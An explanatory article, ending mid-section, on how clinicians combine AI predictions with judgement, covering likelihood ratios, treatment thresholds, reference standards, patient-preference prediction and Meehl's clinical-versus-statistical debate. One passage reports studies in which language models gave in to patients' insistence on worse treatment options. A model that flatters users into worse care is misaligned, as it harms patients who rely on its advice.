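# Clinical judgement and the combining of AI predictions in medical decisions

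## How signals become a medical decision

Medical decision-making means deciding what a patient probably has, what is likely to happen to them, and what to do about it. Clinicians have long relied on the patient's account, a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now provide additional information. Some analyze images, others compute risks from health records, and others answer questions about a case in ordinary language. Much of their output consists of predictions, which are estimates of something unknown about the patient, usually given as probabilities.

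A hypothetical patient, a 71-year-old man with a weak heart, has coughed for two months and lost some weight. A blood test shows a slightly raised level of a tumour marker, a substance that some cancers release. An AI system reads his chest scan and flags a small nodule in the right lung as probably malignant. The hospital's software calculates a high risk score from his age, smoking history and past illnesses. He mentions that he looks after his wife and dreads an operation.

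The cough, the marker, the flag and the score are signals, which are pieces of evidence that change the probability of a diagnosis or outcome. Synthesis means combining these signals into one assessment, and then combining that assessment with what the man could gain or lose. Should the doctor, a formula, the AI, or some of them together do this?

Doctors customarily turn the signals into a decision. Clinicians interviewed for Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* described clinical reasoning as a skill that takes years to learn, is partly unconscious and is open to bias. They thought an AI's output should be treated like an outside opinion, as an estimate with some uncertainty. Judging whether doctors combine such estimates well requires knowing the correct way to combine them, which for a single signal is a short calculation.

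### What one result does to a probability

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The man instead wants to know how likely he is to have cancer given his positive result. This is the post-test probability, and calculating it also requires the pre-test probability, which is the probability of disease before the result arrives.

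Suppose his doctor estimates a 10% pre-test probability of cancer from his cough, weight loss and smoking, and the AI reading has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 men like him, 100 would have cancer, and the AI would flag 80 of them. It would also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 men without cancer. Of the 170 flagged men, 80 would have cancer, or about 47%. Of the 830 men not flagged, 20 would have cancer, or about 2.4%.

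The likelihood ratio gives the same answers faster. It is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds that the disease is present, where odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

- positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8
- negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 8 gives 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or 47%. Multiplying the original odds by 0.22 gives about 2 to 81, a probability of 2.4%.

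Many people expect a higher figure than 47% from a test that is right 80 or 90% of the time. The figure is this low because 900 of the men don't have cancer, and the small fraction of them who are wrongly flagged outnumber the men whose cancer is detected. The same flag can therefore mean very different chances of cancer in different patients, depending on how likely cancer was before the test.

| Pre-test probability | After a positive result | After a negative result |
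|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 84% | 13% |

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of how likely the disease is, which is often the least certain number in the calculation. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, suggest starting with how common the disease is in the population and revising that figure after the history and examination. If the clinical team is unsure, they advise repeating the calculation with several sensible starting values to see whether the conclusion holds.

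Parikh and colleagues also show how signals combine, using a patient who may have glaucoma, an eye disease that affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India. A positive laser scan of the nerve fibres is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, but on its own it raises the probability only to about 38%. In a full examination, raised eye pressure (likelihood ratio 6.25) takes the probability from 2.5% to 16%, a damaged optic disc (20) takes it to 79%, and the laser scan (20) takes it to 98.7%. Parikh and colleagues round the starting odds up, so the exact figures would be a little lower. Multiplying the ratios together in this way is correct only if the signals do not rest on the same evidence.

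A likelihood ratio comes from a group of patients and may not fit an individual patient. For example, sensitivity is usually lower in early disease than in severe disease. A doctor who uses the ratio of 8 for the man with the nodule is assuming that the man resembles the patients in the study that produced it. With laboratory tests, clinicians often know roughly how the error varies between types of patient. Health Education England warns that the features that make an AI prediction unreliable may be more complex and often unknown, and that performance can drop sharply near the limits of what the system was built for.

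### When a probability is high enough to treat

A 47% chance of disease may justify starting an antibiotic but not removing part of a lung. In *Therapeutic decision making* (1975), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this intuition into a rule by defining a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the reasoning. Call *benefit* the amount by which a sick person is better off with the treatment than without it. Call *harm* the amount by which a person without the disease is worse off with the treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is *p*, then treating brings an expected benefit of *p* × benefit and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × harm. The two are equal at

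treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

and above that point treatment wins.

For the man with the nodule, the weak heart makes an operation dangerous and also limits how many years a cure would add. Suppose the harm is 3 and the benefit is 2, where only the ratio matters. These values express how much the outcomes matter to this patient, which no test can measure. The threshold for operating is then 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%. At 47%, the expected benefit of operating is 0.47 × 2 = 0.94 and the expected harm is 0.53 × 3 = 1.59, so he should not have the operation on this evidence. A fitter man with a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4 would have a threshold of 20%, so the same scan result would justify surgery for him.

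The formula applies when no further test is available. For cases where one is, Pauker and Kassirer later derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test first and use the result to decide whether to treat. The width of this middle range depends on the test's accuracy and risks. For the nodule, the obvious test would be a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample through a needle, though it carries risks of its own.

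The man's case also shows that a weak signal can change a decision. His odds are 8 to 9 and the 60% threshold corresponds to odds of 3 to 2, so any further independent signal with a likelihood ratio above about 1.7 would take him past the threshold. The tumour marker might do this, if it adds anything the doctor had not already counted. A different starting estimate could also change the decision. If a second doctor had found the man's story more worrying and started from 20%, the same flag would have raised that doctor's estimate to 67%, which is past the threshold. Two doctors can therefore reach opposite decisions even if they trust the AI equally and agree entirely about harms and benefits.

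### Three kinds of AI that supply signals

Image classifiers are the most established. Developers train them on large numbers of images with known labels, and the software then gives each new image a score for how strongly it suggests the disease. A cut-off turns the score into a flag. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so the 80% and 90% in the example depend on the cut-off as well as the software. The man's doctor would also like to know whether the nodule scored just above the cut-off or far above it, which a flag alone doesn't show. Parikh and colleagues make the same complaint about their laser scanner, which scores eyes from 0 to 100, and would prefer a separate likelihood ratio for each band of scores.

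*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. An authorisation permits a company to sell a device, but Lee and Youn caution that it does not show how many hospitals use it.

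Risk models use health records to estimate, for example, the chance that a patient will deteriorate on the ward or return to hospital within a month. Unlike a test result, this estimate is already a post-test probability, which takes into account how common the outcome is. A doctor who treats a risk of 30% as a likelihood ratio and multiplies it into an existing estimate is therefore making a mistake. Many of these models also use only measurements from a single moment. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, describe two patients, one declining and one recovering, whose measurements match at a given moment. The model gives both the same prediction, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care.

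Language models are AI systems trained on text that can take a case description and answer with diagnoses, tests or plans. They are the newest of the three kinds and by far the most flexible. Because a language model has no fixed target disease or cut-off, it has no single sensitivity or specificity. Its answer is also often a ranked list without probabilities. This makes its output hard to use in the arithmetic above, even when the list is good.

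Clinicians have adopted these tools quickly. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of US physicians in a Doximity survey said they use AI daily. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians ask an AI medical questions. The platform grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Only 13.9% of the queries concerned diagnosis, and questions about treatment and management were more common. The analysis measured use but did not assess whether the answers were right or helped anyone. Three of its authors came from OpenEvidence, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026).

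### How a study decides who was ill

Measuring sensitivity or specificity, or comparing a doctor's accuracy with an AI's, requires knowing which patients really had the disease. Researchers call the method they use to determine this the reference standard. For the man with the nodule it would be a pathologist's examination of the tissue, and for many infections it is a laboratory result such as a culture.

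Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test. Researchers may then decide in advance on a rule for combining several imperfect tests, or ask a panel of experts to study each patient's file and agree on a diagnosis.

*A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* tested a new blood test and had a panel of three physicians label each patient, with the majority deciding. Each physician worked without seeing the others' labels or the new test's result. A panel that has seen the result may lean towards it and make the test look better than it is, which researchers call incorporation bias. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, withheld the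 results of all but one of its tests from the panel. It also sent 20 patients to two separate panels to check how far the panels agreed.

A panel's diagnosis is still an opinion. In the infection study, the physicians labelled patients who had both a bacterial and a viral infection as bacterial, because doctors manage them similarly to patients with only a bacterial infection. That is sensible, but it means the right answer was defined partly by treatment. Most panels are also small. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used panels. Of the 63 that reported the panel's size, 29 had two members and 18 had three. In 83% of the 81 studies, key details of the method were incomplete.

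A panel's errors distort the measured accuracy of any test judged against it. Suppose an AI is never wrong, but the panel misses 10% of true cases and labels 5% of healthy people as ill. If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the panel labels 90 of them as ill, along with 45 of the 900 healthy people, which makes 135 supposed cases. The AI flags only 90 of those 135, so its measured sensitivity is 67% and it appears to miss a third of all cases. An AI that shares the panel's errors, however, will look better than it is.

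Tests of language models often use a third standard, the final diagnosis in a published case report. That diagnosis usually rests on strong evidence, sometimes a biopsy or an autopsy. But journals like unusual cases and seldom publish unsolved ones. The model's training data may also have included the article. A high score on published cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how well a model would diagnose an ordinary patient, such as a man with a cough.

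The difficulty is worst where medicine has no settled definition of the disease. Sokol and colleagues use the example of sepsis, in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. The current criteria for children require a suspected infection, which in practice means that a physician ordered a test for microbes. Physicians order too many of these tests. The label in the record therefore depends partly on what a doctor suspected, and an AI trained on such records can learn doctors' mistakes along with their skill. If a study then takes its reference standard from the same kind of record, the AI scores higher for repeating those mistakes.

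## Prediction and judgement as separate parts of a decision

The harm and benefit that set the treatment threshold for the man with the nodule came from judgement, not prediction. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome of each action would be. Doctors often predict and judge at once. A doctor who says "It's probably nothing, let's leave it" is estimating the chance of cancer and also judging how bad it would be to miss one.

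The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) argue in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that recent progress in AI amounts to a fall in the cost of prediction, and ask how this affects the value of judgement. One of their examples is a bank checking a card payment. If the bank knows the payment is fraudulent, it refuses to pay. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer or by paying a thief. Working out those losses takes judgement, which requires time and effort.

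### A safe action and a risky action

In their model, a safe action pays S whatever the true state of the world. A risky action pays R in the good state and r in the bad one, with S somewhere in between. If *p* is the probability of the good state, the risky action has an expected payoff of *p*R + (1 − *p*)r. This is more than S when

*p* > (S − r) / (R − r)

which is the treatment threshold in different notation, with S − r as the harm and R − S as the benefit.

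Agrawal and colleagues apply the idea to radiology. The invasive examination is the safe action, because it settles what the mass is, and leaving the mass alone is the risky one. Suppose an AI predicts a 70% probability that a woman's nodule is harmless. A biopsy is worth 6 to her either way, while waiting is worth 10 if the nodule is harmless and 0 if it is cancer. Waiting is therefore better for her when the probability that the nodule is harmless is above 60%. At 70%, waiting has an expected payoff of 7, so she should wait.

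Now suppose that a delay could take away her chance of a cure, so waiting is worth −20 if she has cancer. The threshold rises to 26/30, or about 0.87. Waiting is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so she should have the biopsy instead, even though the prediction is still 0.70.

This is also a reason to be careful with an AI that returns "biopsy recommended" instead of a probability. That recommendation already depends on a value for r, which may differ from hers.

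### When better prediction makes judgement more valuable

Working out how good or bad the result of an action would be is worthwhile only if it might change what someone does. A doctor might send every patient with a nodule for a biopsy because there are ten equally likely causes that no scan can tell apart. The doctor then gains little by discussing with each patient whether waiting would be better for a scar, an old infection or a slow-growing tumour, since nobody knows which one the patient has. Once an AI can identify a cause, the doctor can think about that one and ignore the other nine. Each further cause the AI learns to identify also becomes worth thinking about.

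Agrawal and colleagues put this into a formula. In the states that the AI can identify, the decision-maker works out the payoffs, and in the rest takes the safe action. The expected payoff is

P × λ × (*v*R + (1 − *v*)S) + (1 − P) × S

where P is the combined probability of the states that the AI can identify, *v* is the chance that the risky action turns out to be the better one in a given state, and λ is the quality of judgement, from 0 to 1, which is lower when working out a payoff takes longer. With R = 10, S = 6 and *v* = 0.5, an identified state is worth 8λ instead of 6. If the AI can identify two of the ten states, improving λ from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.16 to the expected payoff. If it can identify eight, the same improvement adds 0.64. Here cheap prediction does make judgement more valuable.

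*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats judgement as the ability to notice something that the usual payoffs leave out, either a hidden opportunity, which raises R, or a hidden cost, which lowers it. Suppose that R = 10, S = 6 and r = 0, that the hidden factor is worth 5, and that the two states are equally likely.

- Without a prediction, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decision-maker takes the safe one. Noticing an opportunity raises the 5 to 7.5 and changes the decision. Noticing a cost lowers it to 2.5 and changes nothing.
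- With a reliable prediction of the good state, the risky action is worth 10 and becomes the obvious choice. Noticing an opportunity now changes nothing. Noticing a cost lowers the 10 to 5, and the safe action is better after all.

Better prediction therefore makes it more valuable to notice hidden costs and less valuable to notice hidden opportunities. For someone equally good at both, better prediction makes judgement more valuable overall only if the risky action's possible loss relative to the safe action, S − r, is more than twice its possible gain, R − S. In this example the loss is 6 and the gain is 4, so that person's judgement becomes less valuable overall.

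Agrawal and colleagues applied the model to radiology when they presented it at a workshop. They said that as predictions improve, more patients can safely avoid an invasive test, and the valuable skill is recognising a patient who should have one anyway. This might be someone who would lie awake every night during months of uncertainty.

Agrawal and colleagues also explain why people will hand over some decisions that they could have improved. They assume that the more kinds of decision a person watches over, the worse the person judges each one. The best plan is then to concentrate on the decisions where judgement matters most and let the AI's prediction settle the others. A doctor who does this keeps formal authority over every case but leaves to the AI some that a closer look would have improved, because looking closely at everything would make the doctor worse at the most important cases.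 If cases of the important kind become more common, the doctor should hand over an even wider range of the rest.

### The argument for a lasting human role

Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They conclude that a doctor working alone doesn't separate the prediction from the judgement, whereas with AI the software predicts and then the doctor judges. One dermatologist said that if an AI classified a mole as melanoma and the dermatologist disagreed, they would still have the mole removed. Removing a harmless mole does little harm and missing a melanoma can kill, so even a modest probability of melanoma justifies removal.

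All 17 dermatologists interviewed said that the physician must make the final decision. None had used AI in clinical practice, and 11 worked at the private clinic where Göndöcs is operational director, so the interviews are better evidence of what dermatologists expect than of what works.

The case for keeping a human in this role runs as follows:

1. A decision needs payoffs as well as probabilities.
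2. In medicine, the payoffs depend on the patient's values.
3. Nobody can write those values down completely in advance.
4. So a human must supply them when the decision comes.

The economists' model can't establish this conclusion, because Agrawal and colleagues assume from the start that only humans can judge.

A decision requires valuing the possible outcomes, although rough values are often enough. Antibiotics for bacterial meningitis, for example, are the right choice on almost any set of values. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* grants that doctors could default to a treatment that was clearly best, but points out that many choices have no medically superior option.

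There is also good evidence that the right decision depends on the patient's values. *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral* compared immediate referral with watchful waiting for women with breast symptoms. Once the researchers took the women's own preferences into account, 25 of 35 favoured waiting. When the researchers raised the probability of cancer after waiting to 18%, only 10 did. The women evidently had different thresholds, so no single referral rule would have suited all of them.

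### The patient's judgement and the clinician's

On this argument, a human must supply the values, but that human need not be the doctor. The man with the nodule knows how bad it would be to spend two months unable to look after his wife, and his doctor doesn't. A doctor who decides without asking him is predicting his values, and this prediction can be wrong like any other. Similarly, the dermatologists in Göndöcs and Dörfler's study assumed that patients would be reluctant to accept a diagnosis from an AI, but hadn't asked them.

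Clinicians often wrongly predict what patients want. *Difference in time and risk preferences* notes that physicians often decide according to their own attitudes to risk and delay instead of the patient's. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a study of metastatic pancreatic cancer, clinicians' preferred treatment usually matched the wishes of patients who wanted drug treatment, but matched far less often for patients who wanted only symptom relief. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, since they were unlikely to offer the decision aid to patients who clearly needed symptom relief alone.

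Doctors can also misjudge how much say a patient wants. *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference* surveyed people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and found that 44.5% of patients wanted to choose their first treatment together with a physician. The most common arrangement in practice, reported by 33.2%, was to leave everything to the physician. Asked about the period after the disease had stabilised, 31.7% of physicians thought their patients preferred to make the final decision themselves, which was not among the patients' two most common answers.

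Even when patients state their wishes, their medical records may not reflect them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time.

Clinicians must use their own judgement to decide how far to go along with a wish that seems likely to harm the patient, and how to weigh one patient's benefit against other people's needs. This is a different task from saying what the patient's life is like, and a clinician who is good at one may not be good at the other.

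### Predicting what a patient wants

Some good evidence supports the claim that nobody can write down their values in advance. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them in case they lost the ability. Over five scenarios, 9 revised at least one stated preference. One participant cut the settings for acceptable pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be a burden. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways.

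Agrawal and colleagues concede that an AI may be able to infer values that nobody has written down. Each time a human overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the machine gains an example to learn from, and with enough examples prediction can replace judgement. They see rare events, privacy and workers' reluctance to train their replacements as obstacles. They add that human judgement is biased, so having less of it may sometimes improve decisions.

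Researchers have begun to test whether a patient's past choices reveal their payoffs. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, the language model GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 study of choices about kidney transplants, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used 605 synthetic patients who differed more in what they wanted. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five.

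GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better. The larger problem is that a statistical model generated the kidney patients' choices from a fixed set of preferences, which guaranteed that their values could be written down. The experiments therefore show that a language model can recover a stable set of values from a few choices, but they can't show whether real patients have such a set.

Prediction is most useful when patients cannot say what they want. A relative must then usually make the choice the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Relatives often get the factual question wrong. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, 41.8% misjudged how their partner felt about choosing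 where to die.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested software on the same task, with data from 1,811 Swiss adults. The software predicted whether a person would want resuscitation after their heart stopped. It did better than the person's own partner, which is a low standard, but even at its best its accuracy was 70.6%, so about three in ten predictions were wrong. That accuracy is modest for a yes-or-no question, since always giving the more popular answer would be right more than half the time.

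*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects to such predictors on principle, arguing that a decision should follow from the patient's own values and not from what people of the same age or income tend to want. The objection is strongest against software that uses only demographic data. It is weaker if the alternative is a relative who guesses wrong more often than the software.

### Letting the AI ask

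Most patients can speak, so a language model can ask them what they want. The payoffs would then still come from a human, the patient, and the argument would not be a reason to involve a clinician. Such an interview seems feasible. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients in which a chatbot took patients' histories before they saw a specialist and shortened the consultation by 28.7%. The chatbot asked about symptoms, though, and eliciting values may be harder.

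The model would also have to act on the patient's answers. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two case descriptions and added a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. Telling one of the models to list the patient's values before reasoning did not make it more responsive to them. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 on the scale and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0, so the choice of model could affect the recommendation more than the patient's statement did.

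Basu's experiment was a small pilot in which the models rated their own recommendations. No clinicians answered the same cases, so nobody knows how much the recommendations should have changed.

Models can also give in too easily. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested what happens when a patient asks for an option that is worse by the study's standard of care. By the fifth turn of the conversation, models had switched their advice 45.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% when the patient expressed no such preference. The figures were almost the same when a caregiver asked instead. A good adviser would change their advice when a patient reveals what matters to them, but not when the patient merely insists. Together, the two experiments suggest that these models have trouble telling the difference.

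When a patient's wishes conflict with other considerations, a model has to weigh them against each other, as a clinician does. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Each dilemma stated the wishes of the patient or their representative and offered two medically reasonable options. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm and being fair to others.

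The physicians disagreed a great deal, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. Each model, by contrast, nearly always gave the same answer when asked again. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among the physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a weight of 6 to 13%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. The exact percentages are uncertain because physicians who relabelled the cases often disagreed about which values an option served. But GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were still among the furthest from the physicians after the relabelling.

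Chandak and colleagues worry that a single widely used model would apply the same priorities to everyone, while a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor. The concern is real, but their results also raise one about doctors, because if physicians split almost evenly over the same patient with the same stated wishes, that patient's care depends on who is on duty. On the similar problem of fairness between patients, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models put equal distribution of resources above benefit to the patient, but the researchers have yet to compare this with the choices of clinicians or families.

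Asking about a patient's values may also change them. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 189 emergency patients with advanced cancer to read advice from a senior clinician or from one of two language models. They then measured how much the patients' preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed. By the trial's criterion, both models were no worse than the clinician at changing these preferences. The trial did not test whether the new preferences suited the patients better than the old ones.

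## Whether a formula or a clinician combines evidence better

Even if the patient supplies the values, someone or something must still combine the signals into a probability. Psychologists argued about this step long before hospitals had AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished gathering facts about a person from combining them into a prediction. The facts may include a clinician's own observations, such as how anxious a patient looks. He asked whether the facts should be combined clinically, by an expert who weighs them informally, or statistically, by a fixed rule derived from past cases.

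As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl compared formulas with clinicians only on questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide unless admitted to hospital. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The formula and the clinician had to have the same facts, and the better method was the one that predicted better on average.

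### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison Meehl found was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess compared this method with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists. His predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. His predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

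By 1954, about 20 studies had compared a statistical method with expert judgement. The statistical method did at least as well in every one, even though the experts had extra information in several. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 such studies and found the same result in virtually all of them.

Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons of formulas and clinicians. According to Recht, the formula was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) analysed 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured formulas, 10% favoured clinicians and 38% favoured neither. So a formula is rarely worse than a clinician but often not much better, and in those cases the best reason to use one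 may be that it costs little.

### Why simple formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that experts are good at knowing which facts matter but poor at combining them. One of his examples is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded its features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a severity rating isn't quite a forecast of survival, but the doctors had evidently recorded useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect.

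The formulas are linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add the results. A linear model is called proper if its weights are the ones that best fit known outcomes, and improper if they are chosen another way, such as by making them all equal or fitting them to an expert's past answers. A model fitted to an expert's answers usually predicted better than the expert, because it applied the expert's policy the same way every time.

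Dawes and a colleague then tried random weights, fixing only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. The random weights predicted about as well as the models of the experts, so the experts' own weights had added little accuracy. Equal weights predicted better than either. The table shows correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

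| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

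Equal weights predicted better than fitted ones in three of the four rows because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per fact to predict better than equal weights on new cases. The grades came from only 90 students with 10 facts each. Fitted weights predicted clearly better on the psychiatric data, which covered 861 patients with 11 scores each.

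### Three signals with equal weights

Suppose a clinic wants to rank patients with lung nodules by how likely they are to have cancer, using the nodule's diameter, the years of smoking and the level of a tumour marker. Adding millimetres to years would be meaningless, so the clinic first standardises each measurement by subtracting the average among its patients and dividing by the standard deviation, which reflects how widely the values vary.

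| Signal | Average | Standard deviation | Patient A | Standardised | Patient B | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter (mm) | 10 | 4 | 12 | +0.5 | 18 | +2.0 |
| Years of smoking | 20 | 15 | 50 | +2.0 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Tumour marker | 3 | 2 | 4 | +0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | **+3.0** | | **+1.0** |

With equal weights, A ranks above B. Now suppose that the ideal weights are really 1.5 for diameter, 1 for smoking and 0.5 for the marker. A still scores 3.0 and B scores 2.0, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. If the three signals are unrelated to one another, the correlation between the equal-weight score and the ideal score across all patients is

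(1.5 + 1 + 0.5) / √(3 × 3.5) ≈ 0.93

where 3 and 3.5 are the sums of the squared weights. The equal-weight score therefore keeps 93% of the ideal score's correlation with the outcome, even though one of its weights is a third too low and another is twice what it should be.

A doctor may know the ideal weights but apply them a little differently from day to day. If this random variation has half the standard deviation of the ideal score, the doctor's ratings keep only 1/√1.25, or 89%, of the ideal score's correlation with the outcome. The doctor then predicts slightly worse than the formula, despite understanding the disease better than the formula's designer.

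The sum only ranks patients. To compare it with a treatment threshold, the clinic would have to check what proportion of past patients with a similar sum had cancer. Dawes defends measuring success by correlation on the grounds that most social choices mean picking the best from a set of options. A ranking is enough to order a waiting list for scans, but a man deciding whether to have an operation needs to know his probability of having cancer.

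### How scoring on averages favours the formula

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition because of how the comparison is set up. If 70 of 100 patients with identical records will recover, a rule that predicts recovery for all of them is right 70 times. A doctor who has only the record might try to pick out the 30 who won't recover, but with nothing to tell the patients apart, the doctor will be right about 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 times. Nobody restricted to the record can expect to beat the rule, provided there are enough past cases to learn from and future cases resemble them.

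This means that a clinician who hopes to beat a well-fitted formula needs information from outside the record. The finding is still informative, because many clinicians expected to win under these rules.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a rare fact that should override a statistical prediction. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday at 90%, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, and its designer could not have listed every such fact in advance.

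Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such things, but replied that one can still count how often their resulting guesses are right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their mistaken overrides outnumber the correct ones.

Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor overrides it for 100 of them. If 40 of the overrides are right, the doctor has corrected 40 errors and introduced 60, and the number of correct answers falls to 780. The formula was wrong for 40% of the patients the doctor picked, compared with 20% of patients overall, so the doctor had some ability to spot its errors. But overriding a yes-or-no answer improves accuracy only when the formula is wrong for more than half of the patients picked.

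If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the formula helps only when it is more likely to be wrong than right about that patient. Before the new fact is considered, the odds that the formula is wrong are 1 to 4, so the fact needs a likelihood ratio above 4 in favour of an error. A broken leg easily meets that threshold, but a feeling that the patient looks worse than the formula predicts may not.

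Experience doesn't necessarily teach clinicians when to overrule a formula. Dawes says that people remember cases where they beat a formula more readily than they remember the statistics, and he recommends that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and check them later. He recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors. In the research on that task, only 5 of 29 clinicians had beaten a formula with equal weights, and none had beaten the fitted formula.

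### Testing whether clinicians know something extra

A doctor can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse.

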